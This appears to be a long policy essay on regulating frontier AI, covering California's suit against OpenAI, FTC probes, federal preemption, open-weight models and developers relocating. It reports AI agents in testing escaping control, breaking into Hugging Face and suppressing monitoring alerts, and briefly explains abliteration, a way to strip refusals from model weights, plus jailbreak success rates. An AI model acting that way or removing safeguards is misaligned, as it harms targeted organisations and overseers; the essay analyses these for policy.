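Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit of 16 November against OpenAI makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's argument that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping.

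Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, return money it gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the company would have to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

The state is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The complaint names two OpenAI entities and leaves room to add others. If the court found that both entities committed one violation in each of the 80 or so incidents OpenAI acknowledged, the fines would total about $400,000. If it instead counted a violation by both entities for each person OpenAI had misled, a million people would bring the total to $5 billion. Nobody can predict how a court will count violations, so this fine is a poor deterrent, and the order to change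 practices is probably the more valuable remedy.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. This doesn't answer the deception claim, because a company can mislead the public about a problem its rivals share. The reply is stronger against the nuisance claim, in which the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI could respond that a careful developer has to find out how well its models can hack. The court could accept this and still condemn the way OpenAI ran the tests. It would be bad if developers concluded that testing less was the safest legal option.

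Neither claim relies on S.B. 53. The state had decided that the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the law's reporting threshold, so it could not penalize OpenAI for failing to report it. S.B. 53 also requires a developer to follow its published framework, but OpenAI's legal framework covers internal use in only some cases, so Bonta would have had to find a specific promise that applied to these tests. Even a successful claim would have brought a fine of at most $1 million per violation and no court order.

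The state could still use S.B. 53 indirectly, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets it base a claim on the breach of another statute. However, neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions such an argument in its report on the complaint.

In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated S.B. 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI rejected the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Six months later, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" (Mission Local, 2026). Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* had predicted this difficulty in September 2025, after legislators removed mandatory audits from the bill. Without auditors, the state would depend almost entirely on insiders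 to reveal a breach.

### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

OpenAI had no legal duty to tell the public that it tested its models under constant oversight, but once it said so, Bonta could compare that statement with the company's conduct. Consumer protection law thus creates a middle case between a voluntary promise and a binding rule. A company is free to say nothing, but if it makes a promise that misleads people, the government can sue.

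The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using the same idea nationally. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation began in the summer, and the FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

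The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company later breaks it. Facebook, for example, paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order. Such an order could work much like a binding safety rule for an AI developer, but only if the FTC had already caught that developer deceiving people.

A weakness of this route is that companies can protect themselves by promising less, and they may also disclose less. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. The count of 80 incidents also came from OpenAI. A developer that had never looked for such incidents would have given the state much less evidence.

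Transformer describes an opposing effect. Courts may use companies' published policies to decide what counts as reasonable care, so a developer that promised far less than its competitors might look negligent after an accident. I think this effect is weaker, because it starts only once somebody has been harmed and disappears if all developers make their promises vaguer together.

### Political pressure

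An authority with strong powers may still be afraid to use them. Shortly before the AI Act's enforcement powers took effect, the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A $2 billion fine on an American AI developer would presumably anger him more. The Commission would have to weigh the safety of one model against the risk of tariffs on unrelated European industries.

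Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. By that estimate, the Commission has until early February to show that it will do more than ask questions. But it has some reason to take its time, because losing its first case in court would weaken later ones.

California depends on AI companies even more directly. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) reports that AI brought $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, so financial dependence doesn't rule out enforcement. But he acted after an attack that made headlines around the world. An elected official would have much less reason to act on a less publicized breach, such as a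 skipped test that harmed nobody.

### Federal preemption

Congress can take powers away from even a willing state through preemption: under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar the states from regulating a subject altogether. An executive order can't preempt state law by itself, but Trump signed one on 11 December 2025 that discouraged state regulation of AI and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote S.B. 53, called it "outrageous" to obstruct the states while Congress did nothing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

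According to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026), the federal draft of June 2026 would have taken away states' power to regulate how developers build advanced models, but not how people use them. In exchange, large developers would have faced federal duties, with audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. California's lawsuit is largely about how OpenAI developed and tested its models, so OpenAI could have argued under the draft that the state had no authority over the matter.

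Supporters of a single federal standard have a reasonable case, because a developer trains a model once for the whole country and can't easily build a different one for each state. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, contrasts its uniform rules with a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI also wants a national law but has backed similar state laws in the meantime, hoping they will become the national standard.

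The timing and the choice of enforcer matter more than whether the standard is federal. If Congress removed state laws before a federal office had staff, nobody could enforce anything for a year or two. If only the US attorney general could sue, an administration that disliked the law could leave it unused. The FRONTIER Act partly solves the second problem by letting state attorneys general opt in to enforce it. Congress could solve the first by keeping state laws in force until the federal regulator has issued rules and hired inspectors.

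### Free speech and slow courts

Developers could also challenge disclosure laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. In *Zauderer* (1985), the US Supreme Court let a state require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertising. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report on how they treat categories such as hate speech, because that would force them to express views on contested subjects.

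An incident report that gives a date and describes what a model did should be safe under the first decision. A published assessment of catastrophic risk is harder to classify, because experts disagree sharply about those risks and a developer could argue that the state was making it take sides. California could reply that the developer is only describing its own tests, as a drug company does. A duty to test a model, or to stop using it, would probably be easier to defend because it regulates conduct rather than speech. Legislators chose disclosure because it was the mildest form of regulation, but it may be the most open to this kind of challenge.

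These disputes all take time, but a large enough fine can still deter a developer despite the delay. The European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the EU's highest court did not finally uphold the fine until September 2024. If an AI developer could postpone a fine for seven years and discounted future money at 10% a year, the expected cost of the European fine in the earlier example would fall from about $1 billion to about $0.5 billion. That is still roughly eight times what the developer gained by skipping the tests.

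An order that arrives seven years late is useless, because the developer will have replaced the model many times by then. Regulators need provisional orders that take effect at once, followed by a quick hearing to protect the developer from mistakes. California has no such power over frontier models. Attorney General Rob Bonta could ask the court for a preliminary injunction, which can take weeks, but he would first have to convince a judge that the state was likely to win a case with very few precedents.

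## Dealing with models whose weights are public

An order to withdraw a model works only while somebody controls every copy of it. If a developer publishes a model's weights on a site such as Hugging Face, it can take the model off its own servers the next day, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model, change it and pass it on.

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) makes GLM, and DeepSeek makes the models of the same name. The leading American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December 2026.

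### What publication does to monitoring

A developer's logs, filters and account bans depend on controlling access to the model, according to the British government's AI Security Institute in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Whoever runs a downloaded copy has to do the logging and monitoring instead, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. A bank will probably do this carefully, but a criminal won't do it at all. Incident reporting is also less complete, because developers can't report misuse they don't see.

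M's learned tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in its weights, so users can remove it. One method, called abliteration, needs very little computing power. An engineer compares M's internal activity when it refuses a request with its activity when it answers one, finds the pattern that accompanies refusal, and edits the weights so that M can no longer produce that pattern. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3, and the altered model refused less and could still do most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

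Attackers may not even need to edit the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques (*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but government testers found a similar weakness in the previous version. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to build exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, for ten real vulnerabilities (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

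Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall a dangerous version. If OpenAI had published the weights of the research model involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, it could have stopped only its own use of that model. The AI Office could order a developer to withdraw such a model from the European market, and hosting sites might delete it, but anyone who had already downloaded it, in Europe or elsewhere, would still have a copy.

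Some forms of monitoring are still possible when a developer makes a model's weights public. An authority can test the model before the weights are published and require documents on how the developer trained and tested it. It can also impose duties on companies that host the model for customers or build it into products, and a government can refuse to buy software that uses it. Testing even gets easier after publication. For example, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without needing an agreement with Z.ai.

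### The gap between open and closed models

Governments have some time to prepare, because open models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until a better open model appears.

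The gap between open and closed models seems to be longer for hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines tests of hacking ability. GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open model, did about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that result to 16 October 2026 and gives an earlier estimate for general ability.

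| Source and date | Open models measured | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the leaders since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
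| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |

The estimates conflict on whether open models are further behind in hacking, since CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The measured gap also depends heavily on the choice of test. An earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model for a public test, or the test questions can leak into the training data by accident, so the shorter estimates may understate how far behind open models are.

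All of these figures measure time from a closed model's public release. A company may have had the same capability internally for months before that, as Raschka notes, so it often has longer to prepare than everyone else.

### Fitting a law into the gap

Suppose a developer submits a closed model with new hacking abilities for a 30-day government review on 1 March 2027. On the same day, Congress passes a law whose main duties start 18 months later. If the gaps stay at 93 days and six to seven months, events unfold like this:

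| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | The review ends and the developer releases the closed model |
| Early July 2027 | An open model matches its general ability |
| October 2027 | An open model matches its hacking ability |
| 1 September 2028 | The duties in the new law start |

Even with a 30-day extension, the review would end well before an open model had the same hacking ability. Officials would then have about six months to warn hospitals and software companies about what the testers found. The duties that start in September 2028 would come ten or eleven months too late to cover that open model. By then, open models would match the closed models of early 2028, so the first releases the law could affect would be almost a year more advanced than the model that worried Congress.

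The table assumes that delaying the closed model doesn't affect its open rivals. If developers build the open models independently, a 30-day delay shortens the period in which only the closed model is available by 30 days. If they train the open models on the closed model's answers, a method called distillation, those models are delayed too. Trusted defenders should therefore get access during the review, so they don't lose that month.

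Open models need their own review, but their developers have left little time for one. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. It never ran its own code on the target in 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in about 20.

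A week was therefore enough to show that Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier in hacking, though the results were preliminary and relied on only a few tests. Neither institute could have made Moonshot wait if the results had been more worrying.

### How the law treats open models

The EU AI Act exempts open-source developers from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, developers must let anyone use, modify and share the model, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

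A developer loses this exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It then has the same duties as a closed developer. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who later modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Abliteration uses almost none, so somebody could strip M's safeguards and republish it without taking on any of these duties.

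California's S.B. 53 has no exemption for open weights, and New York and Illinois use similar definitions. But these laws may cover few open models. Raschka's model gallery lists the open model Ergo, for example, with 55 billion active parameters. By the usual formula for training compute, a model of that size crosses the European threshold after about 30 trillion training tokens, but needs about 300 trillion to cross the American one.

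The revenue test exempts other developers from the heavier duties. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, far below California's $500 million threshold. Even if Z.ai trained a model above the compute threshold in 2026, it would not have to publish a safety framework.

Federal policy is even more permissive. The White House's voluntary testing framework explicitly doesn't restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework relies on developers wanting the US government's goodwill, which a company in Beijing has less reason to seek.

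China has more direct power over those companies, and on 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

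These rules could become a release check for Chinese open models, since licensing gives an official a chance to examine a model before its weights leave the country. China's commerce ministry says preventing misuse is one of its aims. But an official could also grant or refuse a licence for commercial reasons, without considering whether the model would help a criminal abroad. The ministry also expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

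In the US, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October. It would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, MeriTalk reports. The bill is in a House committee. AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025) described a similar bill from June 2025 that covered AI from any foreign adversary.

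In November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen recommended also removing Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Their investigators found that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor programming tool all used Chinese models or built on them.

### Evidence of harm

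Attackers use open models. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

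The timing of the British report fits the release of GLM-5.3, whose weights were due at the end of August, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have happened without that release, since attackers were also buying access illicitly. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

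Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). On a set of vulnerabilities in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders, did so in 56. Kumari also reports that a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

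Those are Anthropic's results, and none of the tests involved a real victim. The simulated network in the British and American tests had no staff trying to stop the attack.

The evidence on biological weapons is more limited. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so they may not have been very useful.

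### The case for openness

The break-in at Hugging Face is one of the best arguments for open models. Axios reports that when the company investigated the attack, guardrails on American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model. Investigators have to analyse malicious code, which can easily trigger safeguards meant to stop people planning attacks. Attackers can strip the safeguards from an open model or get round those of a closed one, but defenders who follow the rules may be refused help.

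Researchers can also examine an open model without asking its developer. OpenAI decided what METR's investigators could see and publish, whereas CAISI could run GLM-5.2 as it liked. UK AISI points out that some safety research needs the weights themselves. But weights don't reveal how a developer's staff responded to an alarm or everything the model was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists 16 notable open releases, none of which included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

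Privacy is one reason to choose open models. Lohn (2026) testified to a US commission on China that even major American companies run Chinese models on their own servers to avoid sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Open models can also be much cheaper. UK AISI estimated from advertised prices that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, on tasks that both models solved every time. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

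If all the best models were closed, a few companies and their governments would decide who could use them. In June 2026, the US government cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, which it could not have done if they had already downloaded the weights. Because downloaded weights cannot be recalled, a hospital outside the US that has them is protected from such a cutoff.

The case for publishing weights is strong for ordinary models and weaker for the few that could cause severe harm. Even for those few, the danger of a new release depends on what people can already get. If a new model is no better at hacking than an open model from last month, keeping its weights private protects hardly anyone and deprives users of the benefits of openness. But lower software costs are a poor reason to publish a model that would be the first open one able to help a novice make a biological weapon.

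### Comparing the remedies

Testing before release is the only remedy that can keep the weights from becoming public. Testers should assume that users will remove the safeguards. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place, so it calls its results on safeguards a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A tester with legal authority could require a version without refusals, add good tools, and compare the result with models that are already public.

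The test doesn't cover developers in countries that don't require it, or abilities that other people add to the model later. Its mistakes are also harder to correct than with a closed model, because no regulator can recall public weights when someone discovers what the testers missed.

Delaying a release requires less agreement about how much risk is acceptable. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards and gave selected security partners access. It acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once the weights were public. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic instead chose a permanent restriction, requiring organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities.

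A two-week delay adds only about 7% to a gap of six to seven months. A delay would be more useful if it lasted until software makers had fixed the flaws the model could find and users had installed the fixes. Epoch AI showed why installation matters. For six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Even a longer delay would not protect equipment that its owners never update.

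Duties on hosts would restore some of the monitoring that is lost when a model's weights are published. A company that runs M for paying customers can log requests, filter them and close accounts. The largest models need such hosts. Kimi K3's weights, for example, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Axios reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No company can honestly guarantee a model's security, so a duty to take specific precautions would be more workable.

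An attacker could avoid these duties by using a host in another country, buying hardware or choosing a smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. Monitoring by hosts also reduces the privacy that attracts many customers to open models. A law could reasonably demand less from a company that runs M on its own servers for its own staff, as long as it secures the model and keeps logs.

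Purchase rules are easier to enforce because the government is the customer. They can protect its data and systems from an untrustworthy model, but they don't stop others from using the same model to attack those systems. The China FIREWALL Act would also select models by nationality, so it wouldn't cover an American model with the same abilities and equally weak safeguards. Congress should make sure any ban lets agencies test Chinese models and use them to investigate attacks.

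Kapoor and colleagues favour resilience, meaning stronger defences, which is the only remedy here that doesn't depend on controlling the model or its users. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 arrived less than five months later. The cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have since urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* treats their appeal as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users.

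That goes a little too far, since the restriction on Mythos gave defenders months in which to find flaws. But somebody still has to write a fix for each flaw, and a hospital with old machines and two technicians has to install it. Governments could use the gap to pay for that work, starting with water systems, hospitals and the volunteers who maintain widely used free software.

This approach works much less well for biology. A software company can often send out a fix within days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population takes far longer than the present gap. Tests before release should therefore be strictest for biological abilities, even if that keeps some useful models closed.

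## Relocation to other countries and the case for international agreement

A developer could relocate instead of obeying a strict law or fighting it in court. The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* warns that conflicting state laws could push AI development overseas, and that states may cut their own rules to attract investment. How likely a developer is to relocate depends on which part of the company has to move to escape the law, since some parts can move within an hour and others take years.

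### What a developer can move

Suppose model M's developer has its headquarters, most of its staff and its main data centre in one country. The times below are rough estimates for a large company.

| What moves | Time needed | Main obstacles | Rules it might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Weeks to months | Tax, shareholders, promises to officials | Those that depend on where the company is based |
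| Staff | Months to years | Visas, families, rivals who would hire anyone who stayed | On-site inspection and interviews |
| Data centres | Years | Power, construction, chips | Duties on data-centre operators |
| A training run | Weeks, if enough chips are for rent | Finding tens of thousands of connected chips | Those that depend on where training happens |
| Internal deployment | Hours | Security, export controls | Duties on internal use |
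| Place of release | Days | Lost customers | Those that depend on where the model is sold |

Internal deployment is the easiest to move abroad because a model is a file. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer weights the size of Kimi K3's in about 21 minutes. The developer then needs only enough chips in the destination country to run the model for its own staff.

A training run is much harder to move. The run in the earlier example needed 50,000 chips for eight weeks. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 75 megawatts, about what 60,000 American homes use. A developer can rent a site with that much power abroad if one is available, but building one means waiting for a power connection.

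A developer can move its legal seat fairly easily, but doing so often does little to help it avoid regulation. Neither California's S.B. 53 nor New York's law depends on where a developer has its headquarters. A company that moved from San Francisco to Texas and kept its Californian customers would probably still have to comply with S.B. 53.

### What holds developers in place

California companies raise most of the venture capital in the United States. They had raised $366 billion in 2026 by late summer, more than three times the total for the other 49 states combined, according to Foley's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* (2026). In the second quarter, PitchBook (2026) counted $107.5 billion for the Bay Area and Los Angeles out of roughly $144 billion nationwide, or 75%. GovTech (2026) puts the state's share at around 90%, which looks too high.

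California's share of the money invested was 46.9% in 2023 and 62% in 2025, according to Axios (2026), so it kept rising after Governor Newsom signed S.B. 53 in September 2025. But its share of the number of deals barely changed, and a few very large investments in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the rise. The law evidently didn't deter those investors, but the figures are weak evidence of whether it discouraged small start-ups.

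Capital also gives AI companies less reason to stay in California than these numbers suggest, because most investors would probably still back a company after it moved. AI companies already spend much of the money on chips and data centres outside the state.

Talent is harder to replace. In an agreement with California Attorney General Rob Bonta, OpenAI credited its growth largely to being in California, where it had access to "talent and ideas" (California Attorney General, 2025). If it moved to another country, many of its researchers could stay in California and join a competitor.

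The need for computing power ties developers to the United States more than to any one state. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. That leaves about 10% outside the US and China, and other customers already use most of it. Most of Anthropic's computing commitments are non-cancellable, so it would have to keep paying for them even if it left the US.

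A developer that moved abroad would still need American-designed chips, and the US government can attach conditions to them. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries. The department could write a similar rule for an American company that left to avoid safety testing.

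### Threats to leave, and departures

The best-known threat to leave California concerned OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure and had little to do with AI safety. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving if the state obstructed the conversion, on which $19 billion of funding depended. OpenAI said it had "no plans to leave". Bisnow notes that the company had leased about 800,000 square feet of offices in San Francisco.

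The next month, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring and announced that he had secured a commitment that OpenAI "will remain right here in California" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). The signed text is weaker. OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' duties to the company and its mission. Its non-profit parent only has to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before agreeing to move the headquarters. The promise doesn't cover where OpenAI trains or tests its models, which matters more for safety than where its headquarters is.

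Some companies do move. SpaceX, the name under which the White House now lists xAI, announced its move from California to Texas in 2024, after Elon Musk objected to a state law on gender identity in schools. In 2025 the start-up Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore within months, but it builds agents on other companies' models and so had no frontier training runs to move.

Developers facing new AI safety rules have more often asked for stronger ones than relocated. OpenAI, which had opposed S.B. 53, later asked California to tighten it. In October 2026, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). Such requests are hard to reconcile with a plan to leave, although a company risks little by making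 them until legislators act, and it may want its rivals to face the same duties.

### The game with two countries

In the earlier game, a law that made each developer expect to lose 4 for cutting its testing short was enough to make both test. Now suppose that A is in a country with this law and B is in a country without one. B cuts its testing, and A has three options:

- stay and test, which earns 5;
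- stay and cut testing, which earns 7 − 4 = 3;
- move and cut testing, which earns 7 minus the cost of moving.

A therefore moves if moving costs less than 2. Relocating the whole company would cost far more, but moving only the riskiest tests, or the internal use of one model, might cost 0.5. So the game predicts that developers will move particular activities abroad and keep their headquarters in place.

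The figure of 2 is the advantage A loses by obeying the law while B cuts testing. If a faster review reduced that loss to 0.5, A would move only if it lost less than 0.5 by moving. A regulator can therefore keep developers in the country by making its checks quicker and cheaper, without making them less strict.

The government of B's country also has a reason to keep its rules weak, because the country gains jobs and tax revenue if A moves there, while other countries share the harm from any accident. A's country may then weaken its own rules. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) warn in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that competition could lead states to weaken regulation to give their own companies an advantage.

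Economists have studied a similar problem, the "pollution haven", for decades. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, used data on American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and found that amendments to the Clean Air Act led the companies they regulated to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9%. The companies did not favour poor countries in particular. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, found that the cost of pollution rules affected trade more in industries that could move easily.

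Both results fit the game. Strict rules moved some but not all production abroad, and the industries with the lowest moving costs responded most. AI could respond more strongly, because a model hosted abroad can serve customers in less than a second, while a factory that moves has to ship its goods back. But AI developers could also find it harder to leave, because they depend on one country for three quarters of their most important equipment, and few factories did.

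A count of departing companies also omits those that never started in the country. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* asserts that Europe's regulation is so hostile that its best founders almost always relocate to the US. The article gives no figures, and American investors and customers would attract founders even if the rules were identical. But counting only departures will still underestimate the economic harm the rules cause.

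### Rules for whoever sells in a market

A country can remove most of a developer's reason to relocate by regulating where models are sold instead of where developers are based. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A provider outside the EU must generally appoint a representative inside it, so that the AI Office has someone to contact. If M's developer moved from California to Singapore, its duties under the Act would stay the same.

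Losing access to such a market works like the penalty in the original game. If the market is worth more than 3 to each developer, both test. Unlike a fine that depends on location, losing access also deters a company that has never had an office there.

The EU produces about a sixth of the world's economic output. If the EU also accounted for a sixth of Anthropic's revenue, that would be about $11 billion a year at the company's rate in the third quarter of 2026. In the earlier example, a developer of that size gained $65 million by skipping a week of testing, which is far too little to justify giving up the EU market.

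Developers' behaviour so far fits this calculation. Sam Altman warned in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe, but said two days later that it had no plans to do so. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but both continued to offer their products in Europe. However, the AI Office has yet to punish anyone, so these companies have stayed without facing full enforcement of the Act.

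Companies have been more willing to withhold individual products. In 2024 Meta kept a model that handles both images and text out of the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Europeans miss the benefits of a withheld model but still face some of its dangers, because someone elsewhere can use it to attack them.

Market rules also work badly for small countries. If a country's market is worth only 0.7 to a developer, the developer can stop selling there. Five such markets under the same rule would together be worth 3.5, enough to change the developer's decision. A small group of countries can therefore gain from an agreement even if the US and China stay out.

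### Activities that market rules miss

A company that uses a model only internally, outside the EU, might never place it on the European market. Under the Act's introductory text, a provider's own model does not count as placed on the market when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission can try to address internal development through the risks of models the company sells in Europe. If the company sells nothing there, the Commission has almost no leverage.

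A model used only inside a company can still cause harm in other countries. OpenAI's agents could have broken into Hugging Face from a data centre in any country. An unreleased model may also do much of the work of designing its successor. Only the country where the developer runs such a model could send an inspector.

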